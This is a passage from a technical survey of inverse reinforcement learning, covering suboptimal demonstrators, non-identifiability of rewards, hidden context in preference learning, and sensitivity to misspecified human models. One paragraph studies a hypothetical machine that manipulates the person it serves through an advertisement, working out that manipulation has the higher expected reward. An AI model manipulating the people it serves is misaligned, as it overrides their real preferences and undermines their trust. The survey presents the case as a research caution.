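- **Worst case.** Choose the policy whose largest possible loss is smallest. This can be too cautious and hard to compute. In the example it selects B, which can lose at most 0.3, while A or C might lose far more.
- **Average.** Choose the policy that does best on average over the set. The answer depends on how the designer weights the rewards, and Lazzati and Metelli show that giving every reward between −1 and 1 equal weight favours some policies over others before any data arrive.

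Under the paper's own weighting, the average reward for an optimal demonstrator is 1 for the action taken and 0 for the alternatives in every state the demonstrator visits, so the machine tries to repeat what it has seen. In the three-option example, the machine also chooses B under equal weights, because the constraint keeps B's reward up and treats A and C alike.

Kim and colleagues choose the reward that most separates the average demonstrator from a baseline known to be worse, such as random behaviour. If everyone always picks B, this rule gives B the highest reward allowed and A and C the lowest. The machine then loses 0.2, as the demonstrators do. So the machine can repeat the demonstrators' mistake even when the feasible set contains the true reward.

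Extra information about performance can rule out rewards that rank the options wrongly. Kim and colleagues show that a known difference between two demonstrators adds another linear constraint. If the firm knows that people who pick A earn at least 0.1 more than people who pick B, and that people who pick B lose at most 0.3 relative to the best option, then A's lead is between 0.1 and 0.3 and every remaining reward ranks the two correctly. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) also considers demonstrators known to lose at least a certain amount. If someone who always picks B loses at least 0.1, the firm can rule out every reward that puts B first, though the better option could still be C.

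### Tests with incomplete demonstrators

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that could shorten the journey to a goal. In one version, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last. In the other, each knew only one portal, and no two knew the same one. Every demonstrator took the best route that used only portals it knew. The table shows how much the truly optimal policy would lose under the inferred reward (lower is better), averaged over 20 random maps.

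| Demonstrators' knowledge | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more portal each time | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| One more portal each time | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One different portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One different portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second version is more impressive because no demonstrator knew more than one portal. The feasible-set method combined their knowledge, while maximum entropy IRL barely improved.

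A reward that is the same everywhere would get a perfect score of zero. The selection rule avoids such rewards, but the test did not measure how well a machine trained on the inferred reward would perform. Every bound was 0.1, so the feasible set still contained rewards under which the optimal policy lost 0.1, and the selection rule must account for part of the success. The maximum entropy learner assumed β = 1 for everyone, and fitting β might have improved its results.

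The second experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score answers to arithmetic questions. Each question needed one to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking powers. Five simulated demonstrators each knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. Kim and colleagues checked how often the model scored a correct answer above an answer with one wrong tool. The model did so 64 per cent of the time when the feasible-set method used one demonstrator and 75 per cent when it used all five. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

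Here the new method had an advantage besides the bounds. Its baseline consisted of answers with "unknown" for every tool, so the selection rule directly penalized that error. The maximum entropy learner had no such contrast, so the experiment can't show how much the bounds contributed. In both experiments the demonstrators lacked knowledge but pursued the right goal, so neither experiment tested a demonstrator whose internal reward differed from the environment's.

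### Where the bound comes from

The designer needs to know the bound, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that in practice it is often unknown. They suggest starting with a generous value and lowering it while monitoring performance on held-out data. That works only if the designer can measure performance independently of the demonstrators' judgement. The designer can't tell from the constraints alone that a bound is too tight, because a reward that is the same everywhere satisfies all of them even when every bound is zero. *Reward Compatibility* makes a bound that is too tight less harmful by grading rewards instead of accepting or rejecting them. With b = 0.1, the true reward in the example would then be graded as nearly compatible.

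Economists have tried to do without a declared bound. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) inferred how much a click was worth to advertisers on Microsoft's search engine without modelling how they chose their bids. They assumed only that each advertiser earned nearly as much as the best fixed bid would have. When the size of the shortfall is unknown, their method keeps every pair of value and shortfall that fits the bids. Hartline (2026) explains in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that a larger shortfall leaves a wider range of possible values, and that one way to choose a single value is to take the one with the smallest shortfall.

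That choice brings the original problem back. Someone who always picks B has zero loss, the smallest possible, under any reward that puts B first. But *Outperformance Inverse Optimization* (2026) points out that a suboptimal person's loss is positive even under the true reward.

Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, measured the effect in an experiment where 120 people bid in simulated advertising auctions, held once a second for 25 minutes. The researchers assigned each person a value per click, so they knew the true values. In the second half, people with the highest value lost less than 6 per cent of what the best fixed bid would have earned them. Those with the lowest value lost more than 50 per cent and tended to bid too much. No single bound would have suited everyone, even though they were all playing the same game.

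Choosing the value that implied the smallest loss was about as accurate overall as the standard economic methods, which assume that bidders have reached an equilibrium. But overbidding made its estimates too high, and in one type of auction it overestimated the value of the lowest group by 37 per cent on average. Nisan and Noti reduced the errors by averaging over all possible values, giving more weight to those that implied a smaller loss.

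## Can a mistaken reward be told apart from a different preference?

Nisan and Noti could tell that people were bidding too much because they had assigned each person a value per click. Without knowing those values, they couldn't have distinguished someone with a low value who overbid from someone with a higher value who bid sensibly. Similarly, a taxi firm that sees only a driver's routes can't tell whether he always takes the river road because he misjudges what passengers want or because he likes the view.

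### A reward and a way of pursuing it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner maps rewards to policies, including any faults in the person's planning, and is the kind of function Shah and colleagues tried to learn. The person's policy is π = p(R). Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows π perfectly, and ask which pairs of planner and reward could have produced it.

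Any reward R is compatible with the observed policy π, because for every R there is a planner that ignores it and always returns π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward as what the person wants. The table gives four explanations of the driver's habit. In the last one, he is the demonstrator from earlier who overvalues option B, here the river road, by 0.5.

| Explanation | Reward for the river road and the other road | How he chooses | What a machine maximising that reward would do |
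|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximiser | 1 and 0 | Takes the best road | Take the river road |
| Perfect minimiser | −1 and 0 | Takes the worst road | Avoid the river road |
| Indifferent | 0 and 0 | Takes the river road whatever the reward | Take either road |
| Mistaken | 1.8 and 2.0 | Overvalues the river road by 0.5, then takes the best | Take the other road |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three pairs degenerate, because anyone can build them from the policy without learning anything about the person. The maximiser's reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each state and 0 for everything else. The minimiser pair reverses both the planner and the reward. Reversing both in any explanation, including the correct one, leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged, so we can't tell from behaviour alone whether someone loves or hates what they keep choosing.

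Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues. It implies that if every reward remains possible, then whatever a machine does, its loss under some reward is at least half the largest possible loss.

### Preferring the simplest explanation

The degenerate pairs look absurd, and scientists usually rule out absurd explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that generates something. Applying a pair's planner to its reward generates the policy, so no pair that fits the behaviour can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. But a few extra lines can turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs, so all of them are close to the shortest length possible. Reversing a pair also adds little length, since it takes only two minus signs.

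A degenerate pair that is close to the shortest explanation may still be much less probable than the correct pair. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit of length. If the correct pair were the shortest and a degenerate pair were 20 bits longer, this prior would favour the correct pair by about a million to one. The prior therefore favours a degenerate pair only if the correct pair is longer, and Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is.

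They argue that a correct pair must record exactly how each bias works. In experiments on anchoring, for example, irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine. A correct pair must also classify some choices as errors, and people disagree about which ones are. When Slovic and Tversky studied a well-known puzzle about gambles in 1974, people disagreed about what was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

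Simplicity might still favour the right explanation, though nobody has shown that it does. If people really do have goals and ways of pursuing them, the shortest program for their behaviour may already contain both, and a degenerate pair would need that program plus extra lines. The choice of programming language can also change the comparison, since it can add any constant to the lengths. The reversed pair is harder to dismiss than the others, because it keeps all the structure of the correct pair and adds only two minus signs.

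Examining a decision-maker's internal process can help distinguish preferences that produce the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a strong hand. One version of Alice wants money, and calls because her cards will probably win. The other wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, and calls because his confidence suggests that he has the better hand. Both versions call, but the programs describing them use different information. Interpreting a program this way works only if its variables mean what their names suggest, and brains have no labelled variables. In an online exchange with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes guessed that even a perfect model of a brain would not help without a further rule for inferring beliefs, preferences and biases from it.

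### Assuming that people are nearly optimal

Most IRL methods avoid these problems by assuming that people are good at getting what they want. This assumption rules out the minimiser, who does as badly as possible, but not the maximiser or the indifferent driver, because neither loses any reward. A learner that assumes people are closer to optimal also has to treat more of their habits as preferences.

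A bound on how suboptimal a demonstrator can be allows for mistakes but doesn't identify them. Assuming near-optimality is most useful for ruling out explanations in which people fail badly at something they plainly do well.

### What economists can identify

Economists usually assume that people maximise their reward given their beliefs, and try to recover both the reward and the beliefs. Rawat and Rust explain why choices alone are not enough to do this. In a task with ten states and three actions, the choice probabilities supply 20 independent numbers, two for each state, but there are 301 unknowns: 30 rewards, 270 numbers describing what the person believes each action will lead to, and a discount factor.

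Even a researcher who knows the beliefs and the discount factor has only 20 numbers from which to infer 30 unknown rewards. Setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its observed probability always fits, because a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 1 and these rewards would behave exactly as the real person did. This is the economists' counterpart of the perfect maximiser, since both are built from the observed behaviour.

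To remove the surplus, economists often assume the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. That leaves 20 unknown rewards, which the 20 numbers determine. Rawat and Rust describe research on serialised fiction in which the anchor was to stop reading, with an assumed reward of zero. If the assumed reward is wrong, the model still fits the behaviour perfectly but returns the wrong rewards.

Beliefs need an assumption of their own. The usual one is rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. It excludes the driver who wrongly thinks the bridge is closed. Researchers who want to allow for false beliefs have to know something else instead:

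- **The reward.** Anderson, Rosen and colleagues assumed that professional tennis players want to win each game when they serve, worth 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. With further restrictions on the players' beliefs, they could infer what the servers thought each direction of serve would achieve. They attribute the servers' suboptimal play to distorted beliefs.
- **That some things stay fixed.** According to the survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), An, Hu and Xiao identify beliefs by assuming that rewards and transition probabilities don't change over time. For tasks with no final date, they also need people to have correct expectations about one part of the state.
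- **Beliefs in a few cases.** The same survey describes a method for competing firms that needs accurate estimates of their beliefs at two values of a suitable variable. It found significant evidence that Burger King's beliefs were biased. Assuming unbiased beliefs made the estimated effects of competition too small.

*Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) extends this work to people who find information costly. In the simplest version of its model, a researcher can infer the cost of information and one part of a person's utility from their choices, even if the person's beliefs are wrong and the researcher doesn't know them. The researcher can infer only some features of the other part without knowing those beliefs.

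These results show that false beliefs can be separated from rewards under the right assumptions. But the recovered reward is the demonstrator's internal one, including any deviation from the environment's reward.

What counts as a mistake can also depend on how a researcher writes the model. Suppose the driver avoids the toll road because he overestimates how many passengers mind paying. If the model treats passenger complaints as an uncertain outcome, his error is a false belief that the researcher might detect. If the model only gives each road a reward, the same error becomes part of what he wants. Rawat and Rust report that researchers have done relatively little work on whether poor decisions come from false beliefs or from an inability to optimise.

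A designer may not always need to tell a mistaken reward from a different preference. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues showing that some predictions about new situations are the same under every reward that fits the behaviour.

### Changing the environment

Many rewards that fit a driver's behaviour in one environment fail to fit it in another. Suppose road A leads to a bridge that no other road reaches, and road B leads to a tunnel. If we add 3 to the reward for taking A and subtract 3 from the reward for crossing the bridge, the total for each journey stays the same without discounting, so we can't tell from his behaviour which version he has. If roadworks then connect A to the tunnel, the route through A to the tunnel is worth 3 more under the altered reward than under the original.

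Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that an experimenter who can choose any environment needs only a few of them to remove this kind of ambiguity, provided the person behaves optimally. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a similar result for people who follow the Boltzmann model over many steps. With β = 1, the behaviour in one environment satisfies

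log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ·E[V(s′)] − V(s)

Subtracting the equation for a second environment removes the reward, because it is the same in both. In the task with ten states and three actions, this leaves 30 equations with 20 unknowns, which are the ten state values in each environment. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the values, and therefore the reward, up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact condition under which two environments are enough.

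With more equations than unknowns, there may also be no solution. In that case, the person was not pursuing one fixed reward with correct beliefs in both environments. This could happen if a driver misunderstands only one of the two road networks. But if he overvalues the river road by the same amount in both, there would be a solution, and the learner would recover his mistaken reward exactly.

Observing the demonstrator in more environments doesn't help either if the planner is unknown. If a planner p with reward R fits the behaviour in a hundred environments, then the planner −p, which treats any reward as p would treat its negative, fits it in all of them with reward −R. For example, minimising −R produces the same behaviour as maximising R in every environment.

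### Stating a normative assumption

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour or a plausible reward, and that it can't get these from observation. People seem to have some of these assumptions already, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

Tests with known rewards depend on the assumption that people pursue the reward they are assigned. Another possible assumption is that people's choices are closer to what they want after they learn the relevant facts. This fits ordinary ideas about mistakes, but it can't be derived from behaviour. A driver who switches roads after learning that passengers don't mind tolls might have corrected an error, or might do whatever the last person suggested.

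Stating the assumption lets other people dispute it, and they may well do so, because judgements about behaviour vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways, and a study in which people's accounts of their own values changed with the order of the questions.

### Ratings that differ from the environment's reward

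The two explanations are hard to separate in real data too. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) asked eight people to rate short clips of simulated robots. Seven rated Reacher, an arm that should move its tip to a red target and stay there, and six rated Hopper, a one-legged robot that should hop forward. The clips came from a machine's training runs, so they ranged from poor to good. Participants could replay or skip a clip and chose their own rating scales, which had 4 to 12 levels. The learner used 100 ratings per person for each robot.

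People often gave different ratings to clips with similar environment returns. Kharyal and colleagues say this shows the value of human feedback for capturing "preferences not aligned with the environment reward". Elsewhere, they suggest that human noise probably explains why policies trained on people's ratings did slightly worse than those trained on simulated ones.

The same ratings can fit either a mistaken reward or a different preference. Suppose two Reacher clips both have a return of −13, about the average, and a participant rates the first 6 and the second 4. If a return of −13 deserves a 5, the participant may have overrated the first clip by a point and underrated the second by a point. Or the participant may like smooth movement, and the first clip may have been smoother. In both cases, the ratings are one point above and one point below the deserved score.

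A third possibility is that some of the difference in ratings reflects the researchers' own criteria. Kharyal and colleagues told participants to prefer slow, controlled movement, and to give a higher rating to an arm that reached the target once and then moved away than to one that never approached it. If the return was based only on the summed distance from the target, an arm that stayed halfway throughout could earn as much as one that touched the target and moved away.

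The training results can't show whether people's ratings reflected a mistake or a different preference, because Kharyal and colleagues scored the agents by the environment's reward. With their method, agents trained on people's ratings reached an average return of 1,410 in Hopper, against 724 for an earlier method. The gap between human and simulated ratings was small, so by this measure people's deviations from the environment's reward did little harm. But if people really preferred smooth movement and an agent learned to move that way, the smoothness itself would not have raised its score.

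### One reward fitted to many people

Disagreement between people creates the same ambiguity. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's judgement but isn't visible to the learner. It could be who the person is, the standard they were applying or a lapse in their reasoning. One model covers all of these, because in each case the value of an option depends on an unobserved variable z as well as on the option.

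Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when a Boltzmann learner fits one reward to such comparisons, and every pair appears equally often, it ranks the options by their Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. This ranking may not match the majority's choice or the average of people's rewards. Suppose 60 per cent of people have the first set of values in this table and 40 per cent have the second.

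| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 60 per cent | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Value to 40 per cent | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Average value | 1.52 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Average share of comparisons won | 60% | 70% | 20% |

Sixty per cent of people prefer A to both B and C, and A has the highest average value. The learner still ranks B first, because everybody prefers B to C. People who know this have a reason to lie. If the 60 per cent who prefer A pretended to prefer C to B, the share preferring B to C would appear to fall to 40 per cent, and the learner would rank A first.

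The same anonymous comparisons could also come from people who all share the first set of values but make a particular error 40 per cent of the time. A designer would want to correct that error but would have no such reason to correct a minority's tastes.

Comparisons also omit how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Suppose these students make up 80 per cent of the total and lose 0.1 each when the chatbot mentions the grants, while the other 20 per cent gain 5 each. Mentioning the grants then produces an average gain of 0.92. If the 20 per cent gained only 0.3 each, it would produce an average loss of 0.02. In both cases, 80 per cent of comparisons favour leaving the grants out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method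 can always rank options by average value from comparisons alone.

The fitted reward ranks options by average value when the hidden influences are independent, average to zero, and have the same reasonably ordinary distribution for every option. But that average still includes any error that everyone shares.

The researchers' own method estimates a distribution of values for each option instead of a single number. They tried it on comparisons of chatbot answers, half of which people had judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The options explained 89 and 77 per cent of the variation in value when the method learned from each half separately, but only 53 per cent when it learned from both together. The lower figure showed that something was missing, even though the method was not told which standard applied to which comparison.

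A designer can use the width of a reward distribution without knowing what caused it. When Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each answer by the low end of its distribution, one version of the method ranked a harmful answer above a safe one on 13 per cent of prompts designed to elicit harm, compared with 25 per cent for an ordinary reward model. It was almost as accurate about helpfulness. Wide distributions show where judgements conflict, but they don't distinguish a conflict between two reasonable standards from one between a careful rater and a careless one.

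### Whose reward should count

A designer who already knows a task's purpose has good reason to prioritize it over trainers' preferences. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) keep the environment's reward and use people's feedback to speed up learning. The method estimates how reliable each trainer is and weights their feedback accordingly. One of the tasks is controlling the blood glucose of simulated patients with diabetes, where a trainer's preference for a different glucose level should carry little weight.

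One formula for learning from a trainer's feedback multiplies the weight of an action by (C/(1 − C))^Δ, where C is the probability that the trainer is right and Δ is the number of approvals minus disapprovals. Three net approvals multiply the weight by 64 if C = 0.8 and divide it by 64 if C = 0.2. Lowering the weight makes sense if the trainer is trying to mislead the machine. But a trainer who honestly wants something else would also look reliably wrong, and the formula would then lower the weight of the actions they approve of.

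One argument for siding with the demonstrator is that designers make mistakes too. Kharyal and colleagues motivate their work by the difficulty of writing a reward that matches the real objective. A designer who treats every departure from the written reward as an error can't discover what the reward left out. The firm's reward might leave out scenery because nobody asked the passengers, and the driver might know that they enjoy it.

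Giving a machine too much freedom to decide what people really want is also dangerous. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that can manipulate the person it serves, for instance with an advertisement that makes them buy a product. The person might buy it because they value it, or because the advertisement overrode their preferences. Suppose the machine can earn the person a reward of 10 without manipulation. It assigns a 1 per cent chance to the person truly valuing the product, at 100, and otherwise expects manipulation to leave them with 9.5. The expected reward from manipulation is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5 = 10.4, so the machine manipulates them.

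Much of the disagreement depends on whether the machine will serve the firm's passengers or the driver himself. If it serves many people, its designers must also decide whether to average their rewards. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that giving extra weight to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Even without resolving these questions, researchers could test whether differences in the robot ratings are random error, because Kharyal and colleagues released the ratings together with the recorded movements. If arm speed predicts which of two clips with equal returns a person rates higher, including on clips held back for testing, the difference is not random error. New tests could then distinguish a lasting misperception from a preference for smooth movement.

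| Explanation | Same person rates the clips again | Person says which arm stayed closer to the target | Person rates again with the distances marked on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Difference tends to disappear | No consistent bias | Difference tends to disappear |
| Lasting misperception | Difference remains | Wrong in the same direction each time | Difference shrinks |
| Preference for smooth movement | Difference remains | Usually right | Difference remains |

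Kharyal and colleagues report no repeated ratings, so even the first of these tests would add something.

In the taxi example, the firm could measure beliefs directly by asking drivers what share of passengers object to tolls and comparing their answers with a survey of passengers. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes a test of this kind by D'Haultfoeuille, Gaillac and Maurel, who applied it to people's expectations of their future earnings. The test works even when the beliefs and outcomes come from separate datasets that researchers can't match person by person.

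If the drivers are wrong, the firm could tell some of them the true figure and see whether they change roads. Some might switch only because they think the firm wants them to. The firm could check for this by giving other drivers an equally prominent but irrelevant fact and comparing how many in each group switch.

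## How much does a wrong model of the demonstrator cost?

Suppose the taxi firm surveys its drivers and learns roughly how they choose roads. Its model of them will still be wrong in places. Chan and colleagues found that a learner with the wrong model can do worse than one that ignores the demonstrations, but their simulations don't show how wrong the model has to be before that happens. If small errors in the model always led to only small errors in the inferred reward, the firm could expect the inferred reward to improve as it improved the model.

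Skalse and Abate have proved that several common models of the demonstrator can lead to a badly wrong inferred reward even when the models are almost right. But *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that, under certain conditions, the error in the inferred reward is bounded by the error in the model.

### What the standard models tolerate

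Skalse and Abate treat a model of the demonstrator as a function that turns a reward into a policy. The learner assumes a function f, but the demonstrator follows a different function g. If the true reward is R, the learner sees the policy g(R) and, with unlimited data, infers a reward R′ such that f(R′) = g(R). They call f robust to g if every such R′ is equivalent to R, whatever R is. They also require that the learner infer an equivalent reward when the demonstrator does follow f, and that f can produce every policy that g produces.

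In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) use two standards for whether reward functions R and R′ are equivalent. The weaker standard requires R and R′ to have the same optimal policies, while the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. They suggest the stricter standard for complex environments, where a machine may have to choose among imperfect policies because it can't find an optimal one.

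| Learner's model | Errors tolerated if optimal policies must match | Errors tolerated if the whole ranking must match |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None, and it fails even when correct |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong β |

A learner that assumes a perfect demonstrator is fragile because it treats every action the demonstrator takes as equally good. One accidental trip down road C would lead it to rate C as highly as road A. The Boltzmann learner allows for mistakes, and the shape of the noise hardly matters as long as the best action remains the most common. The finding that this learner tolerates a wrong β assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that fitting β helps when demonstrations are few.

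In these papers, the Boltzmann model values an action as if all later choices will be optimal, whereas the maximum causal entropy model uses a log-sum-exp over later choices. The two models give the same probabilities for a single choice but can differ over a sequence of choices. Suppose one road leads directly to a destination and is worth 1.0, while another leads to a fork with two routes worth 0.9 each. With β = 1, a maximum-entropy demonstrator heads for the fork 64 per cent of the time because it offers two routes. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model would infer that the fork is better by 0.59, although it is worse by 0.1.

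### A demonstrator with a fixed deviation

The three-option demonstrator, who overvalues B by 0.5, takes B more often than A and so fails even the weaker test. A demonstrator with a deviation of 0.1 would pass in this example, but robustness has to hold for every reward the environment might have, including rewards that make A better than B by less than 0.1.

The stricter test fails even at 0.1. A policy that takes A 92 per cent of the time and C the rest earns 1.84, more than the 1.8 from always taking B. The demonstrator's internal reward for B is 1.9, which reverses the order. The learner would still choose the best road but would rank some imperfect policies wrongly.

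Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how far apart two rewards are, because a yes-or-no test can't distinguish a small mistake from a disastrous one. Their distance, called STARC, removes the parts of each reward that don't affect how policies compare, rescales what remains to a length of 1, and halves the straight-line distance between the results. It is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. A reward that gives every policy the same value is at a distance of 0.5 from any reward that doesn't. A small distance guarantees that optimizing one reward instead of the other loses only a small share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

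In the three-option example, subtracting each reward's average leaves 0.73, 0.53 and −1.27 for the environment reward and 0.57, 0.87 and −1.43 for the internal reward. After rescaling, the STARC distance between them is about 0.105. The machine picks B and loses 0.2 in environment reward, a tenth of the 2.0 gap between the best and worst options.

Skalse and Abate also prove that a Boltzmann learner's error stays within a given distance exactly when the demonstrator behaves like a Boltzmann demonstrator for some reward within that distance of the true one. Someone with a fixed deviation behaves like a Boltzmann demonstrator for their internal reward, so the inferred reward is exactly as far from the true reward as their internal reward is.

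The effect of a deviation depends on its size relative to the rewards. If the environment rewards were 0.2, 0.18 and 0, the same deviation of 0.5 would raise the distance from 0.105 to 0.41. No fixed deviation that affects the ranking is safe for every possible reward, because the rewards might be small enough for the deviation to dominate them.

### Nearly correct discounting and dynamics

Skalse and Abate also proved in the first paper that none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. They supposed that small errors in these values would lead to similar policies, but their later paper shows that this isn't guaranteed. However small the error, there are cases where the inferred reward is at a STARC distance of at least 0.5 from the true one, which is no better than learning a reward that rates all policies equally.

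A small error in the assumed discount factor can distort the inferred reward. Suppose a driver can go straight to the destination or stop at a petrol station on the way. Take any reward function, add 91 for driving to the station and subtract 100 for driving on from it. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 values the later loss at 91 from the start of the journey, so the two changes cancel and the learner cannot tell the altered reward from the original. If the correct discount factor is 0.90, the later loss is worth only 90, and the altered reward makes the stop look better by 1. Scaling up both changes would increase the distortion.

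The distortion in this example is one hundredth the size of the changes that produce it, so a designer who could rule out changes larger than 10 would limit the distortion to 0.1. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward.

Wrong transition probabilities cause a similar problem. Skalse and Abate imagine a slippery grid on which someone who tries to move right goes right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward might give 1 for each of these moves, and another might give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Trying to move right earns 1 on average under both. If the floor is dry and every move goes where intended, it earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second, so a learner that is wrong about the floor could return either.

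They also prove that an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can correspond to a complete reversal of the reward. Suppose A is worth 100.001 and B is worth 100. Swapping the two values changes A's share of choices only from 50.025 to 49.975 per cent, but the STARC distance between the two rewards is 1, the maximum. A machine that picked the wrong option would lose only 0.001, but the distance is large because STARC measures loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, which here is also 0.001.

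All these results concern the worst case, so a single pair of rewards is enough to make a model fail. A learner will probably do well if it searches only a set of rewards that contains no such pairs and probably contains the true reward. Skalse and Abate still conclude that guaranteeing accurate inferences about people's preferences may be prohibitively difficult.

### A tiny error in the model and a large one in the reward

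Hong and colleagues measure the error in a model by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the demonstrator. This is the logarithm of the ratio between the demonstrator's probability for an action and the model's, averaged over the actions the demonstrator takes. It is zero when the two agree exactly.

Their negative result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how far to turn a steering wheel. For any set of recorded actions, they construct a demonstrator that diverges from the learner's model by an arbitrarily small amount in every state and under every reward, yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible.

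In their example, an action is any number from 0 to 1, and a parameter θ determines which end of the range is more rewarding. The true θ is close to 0, so low numbers are best. The demonstrator follows the Boltzmann model except in a tiny window around the number 1, where the probability density is a billion times what the model predicts. If the learner observes a single action, and it is 1, the learner infers that θ is close to 1.

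The recorded action counts as the demonstrator's most likely one because the density is highest there. But if the window is a trillionth wide, the demonstrator chooses a number inside it less than once in a thousand times. A longer record would consist almost entirely of ordinary choices, which point to the right θ. Misleading the learner again would require a new demonstrator with a window around each newly recorded action. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and think it unlikely to arise in practice. A driver's habit, by contrast, shows in a large share of his trips.

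### A bound on the error in the reward

The good news is an upper limit on the average error. If θ is the true set of reward parameters and θ̂ the inferred one, then

E‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c)·D

where D is the KL divergence at the true reward, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. As the reward parameters change, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards at least as sharply as c specifies, for both the demonstrator and the model.

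Roughly, this means that if raising a reward parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues give a small grid where the assumption fails. Moving up is optimal when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. They warn that relying on the bound when the assumption fails could hide a catastrophically bad inference.

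The three-option example satisfies the assumption if the learner knows the rewards of A and C and knows that B is worth between 1.5 and 2.5. The demonstrator's divergence from the unbiased Boltzmann model is 0.031 and c is about 0.21, so the squared error is at most 0.30. The learner infers 2.3 for B instead of 1.8, and this squared error of 0.25 is close to the bound, but the learner still chooses the wrong option.

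Hong and colleagues also limit the divergence itself for particular biases. For a demonstrator who discounts by γ* when the model assumes γ, the limit is

2·(number of actions)·(largest reward)·|γ − γ*| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ*))

The error in the inferred reward shrinks in proportion to the error in the discount factor. This need not contradict Skalse and Abate, because Hong and colleagues assume that only one set of reward parameters fits the data best, which excludes offsetting changes like the 91 and 100 at the petrol station. Skalse and Abate object that the assumption fails in most real cases, and that nobody has established how often log-concavity holds.

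The limit can also be too loose to be useful. With five actions, rewards of up to 4, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, it is about 670. Hong and colleagues' gridworld used similar settings, but the inferred parameter lay between 1 and 4, so its squared error could never exceed 9.

### Experiments with simulated and real people

That gridworld had 32 squares, including a distant goal worth 3, a nearer waypoint worth 1, and lava worth nothing. The agent moved in an unintended direction 30 per cent of the time. The learner was given everything except the value of the goal, which it estimated by choosing from 64 candidates. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated the chance of slipping and headed for the goal too readily, while others discounted future rewards too steeply and settled for the waypoint.

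Hong and colleagues varied the strength of each bias in three layouts. The error in the inferred goal value grew less than proportionally with the divergence, and was small when the divergence was small. The same mistake about slipping caused a larger error in one layout than in the others, but it also changed behaviour more there, so the divergence was a better guide to the error than the size of the bias.

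The next test used Lunar Lander with continuous controls and three positions for the landing pad. The learner had to use 10,000 recorded actions to infer which of 32 possible positions the pad was in. One set of simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines pushed, and another had not finished training. The error again rose more slowly than the divergence, and no small divergence produced a large error.

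Ten people then played a version with simpler controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the pooled recordings and treated it as the true human policy. They gave the learner models that mixed this program with a near-optimal pilot in different proportions. As the imitation program's share rose, both the divergence and the reward error fell.

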